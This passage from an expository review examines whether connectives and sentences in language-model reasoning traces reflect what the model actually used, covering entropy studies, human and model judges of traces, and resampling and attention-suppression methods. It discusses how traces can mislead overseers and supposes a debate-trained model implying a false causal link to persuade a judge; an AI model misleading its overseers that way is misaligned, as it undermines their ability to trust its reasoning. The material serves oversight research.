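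Helping models choose better connectives has improved their accuracy only slightly. Park and Lei tried three methods: adjusting the model's internal activity, looking ahead from several candidate connectives, and training on pairs of good and bad choices. With the best method for each of five benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 1.8 points in both 4-billion-parameter models, a figure slightly inflated by picking the best method afterwards. The gain should have been much larger if choosing the right connective were the key to a good argument. The swaps therefore show that disturbing a connective can harm reasoning, but the evidence that this is mainly due to its logical meaning is weak. The largest models Park and Lei tested have about 13 billion parameters, and much stronger models may recover from a bad connective more often.

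### Choosing a word or choosing a claim

Park and Lei had another reason for thinking that connectives mark points where an argument can take different directions. When the model was very uncertain at a connective, its five most likely tokens usually included another connective. But the alternatives to "therefore" could be "so" and "thus", which mean the same thing, so the model may only have been uncertain about wording.

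Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, argue that entropy lumps together different choices. When a model writes "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12", it has chosen to write a connective, chosen "Wait" in particular, and chosen 12 instead of, say, 7. They separate these choices with an exact formula. Let $s$ be the probability that the next token is a connective or a piece of formatting, which they call *scaffold*. Then

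$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_S + (1-s)\,H_C$$

where $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether to write scaffold at all, $H_S$ is the uncertainty about which piece, and $H_C$ is the uncertainty about which other token to write instead.

Suppose the ticket model is about to state the total, and it gives "The" a probability of 50% and "So", "Thus", "Hence" and "Therefore" 12.5% each. The entropy is 1.39 nats, half from whether to use a connective and half from which one to use, although all five openings could lead to the same sentence. Suppose that when the model reaches the figure itself, it gives £60 and £50 equal probability. The entropy there is only 0.69 nats, even though this choice determines the total. A researcher who ranked tokens by entropy would wrongly treat the opening word as the more important choice.

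Papamichalis and Ruane measured how often scaffold is responsible for high entropy in models of up to 3 billion parameters. In models trained on mathematics or on the traces of a stronger reasoning model, scaffold accounted for 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of tokens. In GPT-2 and another older model family, it accounted for at most 3%. So wording inflates the count of forks in the models that reason most, but most of their high-entropy tokens have other causes.

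Tokens outside the scaffold may not be choices about the argument either. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, identified phrases that plan the solution, such as "let's try a different approach". Most tokens in these phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to such a phrase. Many of the others were only variations in phrasing.

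Papamichalis and Ruane tested whether the least predictable tokens in a reasoning trace carry what a model needs for its answer. They cut traces down to half their tokens and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems from what remained, after deleting any restatement of the answer. The model got 8.3% right when they kept the least predictable tokens, 12.4% when they kept tokens scattered at random, and 40.5% when they kept a random unbroken block. Choosing tokens by unpredictability was therefore no better than choosing them at random for finding the useful words. Researchers also disagree about what the predictable tokens do. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work that treats them as carrying a sentence's content and work that treats them as mostly syntax.

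In the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats (1.16 bits) of information about the next token outside the scaffold, slightly more than the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Papamichalis and Ruane take this as proof that connectives influence what follows. But some of this information may be grammatical, because different connectives call for different kinds of words after them. A link between "because" and the next word is therefore much weaker evidence than a link to the next claim would be.

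### Whether models draw the right facts from connectives

A more direct test of whether a model understands a connective is to see what it infers from a sentence that uses one. Familiar subjects make this difficult. Given "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", a model can answer that mangos are fruits without relying on the sentence.

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by using invented words. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader should infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" leads to the same conclusion, because "although" signals that the preference is surprising given the hatred. If the sentence instead begins "Although I love leafy vegetables", the reader should infer that wugs are not leafy vegetables. These inferences assume that the speaker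 is being cooperative and knows what a wug is.

They tested 17 open models of up to 14 billion parameters on 8,880 such items, where guessing would score 50%. On causal connectives, 13 of the models beat chance by at least 5 points, but only one, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, scored above 75% both on words that introduce reasons and on words that introduce results. It also did best on words that introduce examples, with 82%. On "although" and similar words, every model was at chance overall, but some fell below chance when "although" opened the sentence.

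Larger models did no better overall with invented words. When Brubaker and colleagues used real words, accuracy rose and larger models did better than smaller ones. This suggests the extra accuracy came from knowledge of the things the words named, such as mangos and kale. An overseer could easily mistake that knowledge for an understanding of "because", since both lead to the right answer on familiar material.

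The items with "although" are complicated, and a model could fail them by losing track of "love", "hate" and "prefer". The reasoning-trained model also had the advantage of writing out its working, while the others had to answer immediately. The models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so the best current models may do far better.

Bu and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-5, which correctly named the relation between two English passages 46% of the time. Across the 12 languages in their benchmark, DiscoTrack, its most common error was to label a cause as an explanation (222 times). They conclude that GPT-5 can recognise relations that "because" would express, but does not reliably distinguish the cause of an event (the push that made Max fall) from a reason for believing something (the muddy knees that suggest he fell).

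GPT-5 did worse still at supplying a missing connective in English. It chose the right one, or correctly said that none would fit, 21% of the time, and 24% when the prompt included worked examples. People beat every model on every task, though only two people took part and they answered 30 questions per task. Their lowest scores were on supplying connectives, probably because several words can suit the same gap. Bu and colleagues used simple prompts, so these scores may understate what GPT-5 could do.

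### Writing the connective before the claim

Researchers were studying whether models use connectives correctly well before models wrote long reasoning traces. In *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2*, Ko and Li (2020) hid the connective in sentences produced with OpenAI's GPT-2 and asked five people which relation held between the two halves. In one test, GPT-2 completed sentences after being given the first half and a connective. Where most of the readers agreed on a relation, it matched the connective 74.9% of the time. The figure was 81.5% for a version of GPT-2 that was trained on dialogue and chose its own connectives. The most common mistake was a connective whose relation did not hold. These figures are a poor guide to "therefore" because most of the connectives were "and" or "but". Current models also write far more coherently than GPT-2.

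Ko and Li partly remedied this by training a second model to choose a connective after seeing both halves of the sentence. Its choices raised agreement with the readers from 74.9% to 80.4%. They suggest that it did better because it could see the second half, which GPT-2 had not yet written when it chose the connective. A model that opens a sentence with "therefore" today has usually not written the rest of the sentence either, and the word can commit it to drawing a conclusion that it has not yet worked out.

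### What a "therefore" entitles a reader to infer

"Therefore" marks the next claim as a conclusion. A reader can reasonably look for its premises, but the word doesn't identify them and is no evidence that they are sufficient. A correct final answer doesn't show that the word was used logically either. In Park and Lei's tests, most correct chains still reached the right answer with a random connective (58.9% on ZebraLogic and 77.2% on BIG-Bench Hard).

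She can infer even less about what caused the model to write the claim. The "therefore" may have influenced it, either through its meaning or because it was an unexpected word at a point where small changes affect the output, but neither would show that the model used the premises the word seems to refer to. When a step matters, she could borrow Ko and Li's method of covering the connective and deciding from the claims alone how they are related, before checking whether the model's connective matches.

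## What readers assume about an argument, and whether it holds for models

A reader who covers a connective such as "therefore" and works out for herself how the claims are related relies partly on the claims and partly on her assumptions about the writer. Those assumptions are usually reasonable for human writers. Whether they are reasonable for a model depends on the kind of text, and on whether she wants to know what the text means or how the model came to write it.

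### How a reader supplies a missing "because"

Suppose a friend writes, "Book the tickets online. The queue takes an hour." Almost everyone will assume the queue is the reason for the advice, although the friend doesn't say so.

Paul Grice explained such inferences in 1975 with his *cooperative principle*, the idea that people in a conversation expect each other's contributions to serve its purpose. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, summarises the four maxims that go with it:

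- *Quantity*: give as much information as the listener needs.
- *Quality*: be truthful.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear.

The reader can infer "because" from these. She assumes that her friend believes the queue takes an hour (Quality). It would be strange to mention the queue if it had nothing to do with booking, so there must be a connection (Relation). Her friend gave no other reason, so this one is probably enough (Quantity). The reason comes straight after the advice, where a clear writer would put it (Manner). She also has to know that people with online tickets can usually skip the queue, which her friend left out as too obvious.

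In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a related inference in experiments with about 900 people. In one dialogue, a speaker says that Anahita thanked her boss, then adds, "She meant it." Most people mean their thanks, so the second sentence seems to add nothing. A reader can make sense of it by concluding that Anahita doesn't usually mean it. Three things predicted inferences like this: how typical the event was, whether the speaker stressed it with "And hey, guess what", and whether the conclusion reflected badly on someone. The experiments didn't examine "because", but they show readers adding content to a text by assuming the speaker had a reason to say it.

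### Why the inference is usually safe with a human author

One justification is the author's intention. The friend chose to mention the queue and expected the reader to see why.

The other is accountability. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) describes an assertion as committing the speaker to the world being as she says. People also hold each other responsible for what they imply. If online visitors have to stand in the same queue, the reader can fairly complain that the message misled her, even though the queue does take an hour. Her friend would sound evasive if she replied that she never wrote "because". The reader can also ask what her friend meant. Abbaschian cites research in which people were less likely to clear up a misunderstanding this way when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent.

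There are exceptions even among people, such as the strategic and deceptive conversation that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention. The inference also shows only which reason the reader's friend is offering. The friend may really recommend online booking because she earns a commission on it. An implied "because" is therefore a stated link and only indirect evidence of a causal one.

### Asking people which steps a model used

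*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify causal links by reading a reasoning trace. The traces came from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving 15 school mathematics problems.

To find the correct answers, they picked a target sentence, deleted only one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. They always took the model's most likely next token so chance could not alter the result. Another model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were. They took a low rating to mean the target depended on the deleted sentence and a high rating to mean it did not, and they discarded anything in between.

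Each of the 50 questions showed the trace up to the target and offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the changed target began. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

They were right 29.0% of the time on average, and guessing would have scored 25%. The best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. Pooling their judgements helped only a little. On 25 questions at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which no whole number out of 25 can produce.)

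Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces, well above chance, but 20.9% on Qwen's, below chance, so the average obscures a large difference between the two models. The below-chance score suggests that participants were looking for something systematically different from what the test measured, rather than just guessing.

In one sample question, the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began by writing about what to find first. Deleting a more obvious candidate, the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, made no difference, presumably because the length was also in the question.

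In another example, the target multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. The correct answer was the sentence giving Seattle's 20 sheep. Most participants instead chose the one saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. That sentence is a real premise, but the trace repeats it just before the target, so the model could do without the first copy.

The participants looked for logical links, while the deletion test finds sentences that nothing else in the text can replace, so many of their mistakes may have been correct answers to a different question. The test also counts changes that hardly affect the argument. In one question that most participants got right, deleting a sentence only made the model start working out 25% of 16 with decimals instead of dividing by four. And the test had to leave out the sentence just before the target, where a reader would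 most naturally look for a premise, because the model would write it again if it were deleted.

Still, participants had to identify which sentence the model needed, and they could not. Some of the links would have been impossible to guess. In a problem about the price of glasses, deleting the opening "Okay, let's see" made the model go straight to its conclusion instead of first writing "Wait, is that right?"

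Models that read traces have similar trouble. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) used resampling to measure how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one trace, a step suggesting a mistake somewhere in the problem setup had no effect, while a similar step suggesting a mistake in the coordinates of point A raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

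Other models then tried to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best model without training for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on traces with right ones. The result for wrong answers may overstate their ability, because the consequential step in those traces is often the one that gives the answer, which is easy to spot.

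Du and colleagues also point out that a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would reliably have reached the right answer from that point anyway. Their measure therefore differs from logical support too, and a judge that looks for premises will do badly on it for the same reason people did badly on the deletion test.

### A trace, an answer and a debate speech

A *trace* may have no intended reader. Training for reasoning models often rewards traces that end in correct answers, which doesn't directly encourage clear explanation. "Okay, let's see" and a third restatement of the question would break the maxim of Quantity if they were addressed to a person, but in a trace they may be useful to the model or habits that training never removed. A reader therefore can't assume that each sentence is there to inform them.

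*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides some evidence on how useful raw traces are to readers. People with a high-school education saw eight hard questions from an engineering entrance exam, each with DeepSeek-R1's answer, and judged whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different explanations.

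| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | n/a |
| The raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| A case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

"Helpful" here means that the explanation helped participants understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated the raw trace lowest and the one-sided case highest, although a different model wrote that case after DeepSeek-R1 had finished, so there was the least reason to think it described how the answer came about. The low rating suggests that a trace isn't written for the person reading it, but it doesn't show that the traces were unreadable, since they may only have been long or difficult. Most people don't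 see the raw trace anyway. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries.

According to the abstract, traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table doesn't support this, because acceptance of wrong answers was the same with a trace as with nothing. Each acceptance figure rests on only about 100 judgements, so gaps of up to about 13 points could easily be chance, and the rise from 60.4% to 75.0% is barely larger. More worryingly, participants who found a trace helpful accepted more answers than those who found it unhelpful (86.7% against 35.6%) but judged fewer correctly (55.8% against 66.7%).

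An *answer* does have an intended reader. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards relevance and clarity, but rewards truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. Palod and colleagues suspect that this kind of training explains why one-sided explanations are so persuasive. The presumption of relevance is therefore fairly safe for an answer. If a model puts a fact next to a recommendation, the fact is probably there as a reason, though it may not be a good reason or the one that produced the recommendation.

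A *debate speech* is also written for a reader, the judge, but training rewards the model for persuading her. The model has to be clear and seem relevant, but it gains from leaving out whatever helps the other side. It can also imply a causal link without stating one. If it writes "The museum raised its prices in May. Visitor numbers fell in June", both sentences may be true and still lead the judge to conclude, wrongly, that the higher prices caused the fall.

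A debate relies on an opponent with a reason to object that visitor numbers fall every June, rather than on good intentions. This replaces the author's accountability only if the opponent notices the implied link and the judge understands the objection. In the last row of the table, participants who saw both cases accepted the fewest wrong answers, which weakly supports hearing both sides. However, one model wrote both cases, and nobody had trained it to win.

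### The case for presuming cooperation

Models learn to write from human text, most of it by people who wanted readers to understand them, and developers then train the models to be helpful. If people usually write "because" before a real reason, a model that imitates them well will usually do the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using Grice's maxims as norms for designing conversational systems. Developers who did this could deliberately make the presumption more reliable.

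Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a theorem that gives this case some support. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". The theorem shows that someone could work out which sentences entail which from how often they occur together, without knowing what any of them mean, if speakers behave in a certain way.

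They begin with speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe. Let $p(xy)$ be the probability that a text starts with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$. Then $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Suppose each speaker believes ten sentences and picks one at random each time she speaks. Someone who has just said "John has two cats" repeats it with probability 1/10. She must also believe "John has a cat", so she says that with probability 1/10 too. If only half of such speakers believe "John has a dog", the average probability that it comes next is 1/20. This lower probability shows that "John has two cats" doesn't entail "John has a dog".

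Real people don't talk like this, so the main theorem uses *Gricean speakers*. They are more likely to say a sentence if it tells the listener something new, and less likely if it is costly to say, for instance because it is long. After "John has two cats", adding "John has a cat" tells the listener nothing. Saying "John has a cat" twice is equally pointless. For these speakers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

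$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where \$ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping there. The right side compares repeating $y$ with stopping after saying it once. The two are equal when $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself.

The result depends on how speakers behave. If people didn't care whether what they said was true, or often repeated themselves, the probabilities would reflect those habits and the equation would no longer identify entailment. The result also requires exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that getting them by counting ten-word sentences would take about ten million times the training data of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

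A follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The test detected entailment better than chance, but on most of the datasets the pattern was the reverse of what the theorem predicts. Entailed sentences were relatively likely to come next, when they should have been unlikely.

This is probably because people often say things that already follow from what they have said. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, far more than Gricean speakers would produce. About 44% of these were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. Arguments consist largely of sentences that follow from earlier ones, so a strictly Gricean speaker would hardly ever write one out. For example, "Therefore the tickets cost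 £60" is redundant in the theorem's sense, because the price and the head count entail it.

The reversed result still supports presuming cooperation. Human text contains evidence of what follows from what, and on the general datasets, models that predicted text better also reflected entailment better. This is a reason to read a model's "because" in its ordinary sense, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's conclusions follow from its premises, and it isn't evidence about whether the model used those premises. The 2024 paper also warns that the theory may apply less well to models trained on human feedback, which include most of the models people talk to.

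### Whether readers notice a broken argument

Readers who assume the writer is being cooperative tend to fill gaps in an argument, so they should find missing premises hard to spot. The results of an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) fit this prediction. Each of 800 participants read one model-written chain of reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture, and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing premise or inference. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound chains, so the true detection rate for omissions is probably below 39.4%.

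Readers may have had good reason not to be bothered by some of these omissions. People often leave out obvious premises, as the friend did with the online tickets, and doing so follows Grice's maxim of Quantity. But readers can't tell from the omission alone whether the missing premise is obvious or false.

Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", reduced the odds that readers would flag an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would flag an error in a neutrally worded chain, about 38% would flag it in a confident one. Readers' agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed, so a supervisor who asked only about trust would miss the effect.

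Laying out reasoning in steps can help readers find errors, at least when there are few steps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for errors planted in GPT-5's solutions, which came in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. With only the answer, they located 60.0% of the errors. Slightly more participants preferred a format that states a plan and then carries it out, but with that format they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions. The samples were small (the two false-alarm rates match 2 and 5 readings out of 26), so the ranking of the formats is uncertain.

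Participants in this study also said they would rely most on reasoning written as plain steps, which was the format they checked best. But the solutions averaged only about four steps, and each planted error was a wrong calculation or false premise confined to a single place. When Lim and colleagues asked which step introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check, participants' agreement on the plain step-by-step text was barely above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07).

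## Measuring which earlier sentences a model used

People and models are both bad at guessing, from reading a trace, which sentences changed what came next, but an experimenter can find out by intervening. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) applies three methods to the same traces: rerunning each trace from chosen sentences, looking at which sentences the model attended to, and hiding one sentence at a time from all the later ones.

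Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They picked ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. Such problems are convenient because the model can still reach either a right or a wrong answer from partway through a trace, but single sentences may matter less on problems the model nearly always solves.

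### Rerunning a trace with and without a sentence

To test a sentence by *resampling*, the experimenter keeps everything before it and has the model write the rest 100 times. She then keeps the sentence too and has the model continue from there another 100 times. If the two batches lead to different answers, the sentence affected the answer.

Bogdan and colleagues express the size of the difference as a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If answer $a$ has probability $p(a)$ without the sentence and $q(a)$ with it, the divergence is

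$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets match. Suppose half of the museum continuations end in £54 and half in £60 when some step is missing, but 90% end in £54 and 10% in £60 when it is included. The divergence is then 0.51.

In the batch without the sentence, the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and those continuations are not very informative. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only continuations whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original, as judged by a separate model that scores how similar two sentences are. If the original sentence is very predictable, only a handful of continuations can be left, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

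Some earlier researchers had instead stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues did this, calculations changed the answer most. When they used resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"), mattered most. They found the same pattern in a second model, which had 8 billion parameters.

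The two results are compatible. Once the ticket model has written "Let me multiply the price by the number of people", it will almost certainly write £60. Resampling the £60 therefore changes little, but resampling the plan could lead the model to a different calculation.

The same batches can also link one sentence to another. For an earlier sentence $S_i$ and a later one $S_j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i \to S_j) = P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ replaced})$$

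where "appears" means that a sufficiently similar sentence turns up anywhere in the continuation.

One of the ten problems asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In the incorrect trace, the sentence "So, the difference is 187 - 98 = 89" raised the chance of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points. That remark made the model 32 points more likely to go through each step again. Scores can also be negative. The sentence adding up the 4s made the model 22 points less likely to later recheck the 4s in the hundreds place.

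The right answer is 90, but the model counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49. Rechecking the hundreds place, where its count was already right, made its final answer sentence 41 points more likely. So a sentence can have a large effect on the answer without giving a good reason for it.

These scores include a sentence's indirect effects as well as its direct ones. If a plan leads to a calculation, which leads to a doubt, the plan's score includes its effect on the doubt, even if the model no longer needs the plan by then. Bogdan and colleagues therefore consider resampling imprecise for mapping which sentence directly supports which.

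### Where the model directs its attention

When a model processes a token, it uses *attention* to take in information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight, and the weights add up to one. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 separate attention components, called *heads*, each with its own weights. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights between pairs of sentences, leaving out pairs that were close together, and looked for *receiver heads*, their name for heads whose weights are concentrated on a few earlier sentences.

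Heads that behaved this way on half of the problems tended to do so on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to favour the same sentences, moderately more than randomly chosen heads did (0.60 against 0.45). They attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and least to calculations, which broadly matches the resampling results. The match is much looser for individual sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between a sentence's attention score and its average effect on later sentences (1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation).

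A high attention weight doesn't show that the information changed the output, so Bogdan and colleagues switched heads off. Removing 512 receiver heads cut accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37.3%. With 256 heads removed, accuracy was 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, but these results are little evidence of whether the model used a particular sentence to write another.

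### Hiding one sentence from the later ones

*Attention suppression* measures how much one sentence affects a particular later sentence. The experimenter feeds the finished trace back into the model, but sets all attention from later tokens to the earlier sentence to zero. At each later token, she uses KL divergence to compare the model's predictions with its normal ones. The score for a pair of sentences is the average divergence over the later sentence's tokens.

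In the ticket trace, she might hide "Five people are going" and look at the model's predictions at "£60" in step 4. If the model becomes much less sure of 60, the score is high. The words between the two sentences stay the same, so the score excludes any effect the hidden sentence has by changing what the model writes in between. Attention suppression therefore comes closer than resampling to testing whether the model used one sentence directly in writing another. It also takes far less compute, since each hidden sentence requires one pass through the text instead of 100 new continuations.

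The disadvantage of hiding a sentence is that models don't normally process text with parts hidden. Their predictions could change because the input is unusual, and not because they used the hidden sentence.

### The number that seems to need 20 binary digits

Bogdan and colleagues applied all three methods to a trace about how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits seem to need 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and nobody writes a leading zero, so the first digit needs only three bits and the total is 19. These are the sentences that matter most here, with their original numbers:

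| Sentence | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 11 | The number would be 20 bits. |
| 12 | It should make sure, perhaps by checking for a leading zero. |
| 13 | Alternatively, it could convert the number to decimal first. |
| 32 | The last addition gives 419,430. |
| 41 | That number needs 19 bits. |
| 43 | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." |
| 46 | It should check its calculations again. |
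| 59 | "That seems correct." |
| 65 | "So, why is there a difference?" |
| 66 | "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." |

Resampling identifies sentence 13 as important. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when the model decided to try decimal. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in its place during resampling. The two that proposed converting to decimal or going step by step led to the right answer. One of the three that failed began by noting that the first digit is 0110, which is the quickest way to see that the answer is 19. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model had only a plan at that point.

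With attention suppression, the links that stand out run from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, from 43 to 65, and from 32 to 46 and 59. Bogdan and colleagues interpret these links as self-correction, in which the model doubts its first answer, finds that it conflicts with a second one, and looks for an explanation. None of the links starts at sentence 13, which seems to have changed the model's approach. Sentence 12 contained an idea that the model returned to much later.

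A reader might also link sentence 12 to sentence 66, since both mention leading zeros, although they are 54 sentences apart. The link from sentence 12 to sentence 43 is harder to explain as support, because "According to this" in sentence 43 refers to the calculation that ends at sentence 41, and sentence 12 gives no reason to think the answer is 19.

This example shows what the methods can find, but it is weak evidence that they find the right links. A trace of 74 sentences has 2,701 possible pairs, and Bogdan and colleagues discuss five of them, so the links may look tidy partly because of which pairs they chose. The correction was less direct than the five links suggest. Two sentences after the explanation about leading zeros, the model went back to "5×4=20 bits", and its wording was still uncertain several sentences later.

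### Comparing hidden sentences with links in the text

Lee and colleagues ran a larger test using the links between steps that ReasoningFlow records in the text. They computed attention-suppression scores for two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, on AIME and GPQA problems. They then ranked pairs of steps by score and checked how many of the top pairs were also links in ReasoningFlow.

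The scores did better than chance, which is easy because so few pairs of steps are linked. In a QwQ trace of 456 steps, a step has on average about 228 earlier steps and at most about two links, so fewer than 1% of pairs are links. A more demanding baseline links each step to the nearest ones before it, ignoring both the model and the meaning of the text. Attention suppression was not significantly better than this baseline for either model on either set of problems.

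Labelling mistakes explain only part of the mismatch. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 pairs that ReasoningFlow had left unlinked even though their scores were in the top 0.01%, or about the top ten pairs in a trace of 456 steps. The labeller had missed a link in seven of them. The other 23 were either unconnected or connected only through other steps. The indirect connections are a less serious mismatch, because a model might well use an earlier fact directly as well as the intermediate conclusion drawn from it.

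### Unused links or a poor measure

One explanation is that the model often doesn't use the links stated in its text. Levy and colleagues found cases of this by deleting sentences.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation. Their method, AttriCoT, removes each part of the prompt and trace in turn and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write each later part. They also had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the traces and rank the earlier parts by importance. To compare the rankings, they removed the top-ranked parts and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. On school mathematics problems, GPT-OSS's rankings scored 43% to 66% as high as AttriCoT's. So the parts that look important to a capable reader often differ from the ones whose removal matters most. However,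 this scoring favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT measures nearly the same quantity.

The other explanation is that attention suppression is a poor measure of what the model used. Bogdan and colleagues checked it against resampling, which never makes the model process damaged input. They found an average rank correlation of 0.20 between the two methods' scores for sentence pairs, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Those are fair reasons not to expect a correlation near 1, but a researcher with only the suppression scores could infer little about which pairs resampling would rank highly.

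Suppression also works poorly when sentences repeat information. In the binary example, the model reaches 419,430 in sentence 32 and repeats it in sentence 33. If an experimenter hides either sentence, the model can read the number from the other, so both could look unimportant even though the model needs the number. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully dealt with later sentences that have several sufficient causes.

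The formula may also need improving. Bogdan and colleagues describe taking the logarithm of each KL divergence before averaging, but Wei and colleagues found that the released code omits this step, and that omitting it gave better results for all four models they tried. Lee and colleagues describe the version with logarithms, so they may have tested the weaker one. The version without logarithms came within 3% to 16% of AttriCoT on school mathematics and was about level with it on logic puzzles. However, Wei and colleagues deleted text instead of suppressing attention, so their results concern the formula and not the effect of the gap that suppression leaves.

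The comparison with the nearest steps is also not fully neutral. Lee and colleagues told their labelling model in its prompt that the source of a step is usually close by. This is probably true, but the instruction could have biased the labels towards nearby steps, which would help the nearest-step rule. Causal influence is also mostly short-range. Wei and colleagues found that it falls quickly over the first few steps and then levels off into a long tail. A better test would compare linked and unlinked steps at the same distance to see whether the linked ones score higher.

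Models may also represent links that suppression fails to detect. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles with known proofs. They trained *probes*, simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity, to predict which statements the proof connects. The probes did much better than controls given only the words, or only one statement without the rest of the puzzle.

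Zhong and colleagues then nudged the internal activity of a 4-billion-parameter model towards the correct proof structure while it was working. On puzzles it had got wrong before, the model answered correctly in 63 of 363 attempts, up from 47 without the nudge. With three nudges per attempt, it answered correctly in 73. This suggests that the structure affects the model's reasoning, although nudges based on the correct proof might also carry information about the answer. The puzzles state every fact and rule explicitly, so the result may not extend to long, rambling traces.

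The evidence shows that attention suppression recovers stated links poorly, but it doesn't show that models ignore those links. Resampling the same traces would better test whether models use them, but at 100 continuations per step, a single QwQ trace of 456 steps would need about 45,600 continuations.

### When a removed sentence comes back

Resampling a sentence may not remove its content, because the model can write something different there and then make the same point a few sentences later. Any such test has this weakness. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again wherever the content reappears. They call the number of attempts needed to remove the content its *resilience*, and they measure the content's effect using only continuations in which it never returns.

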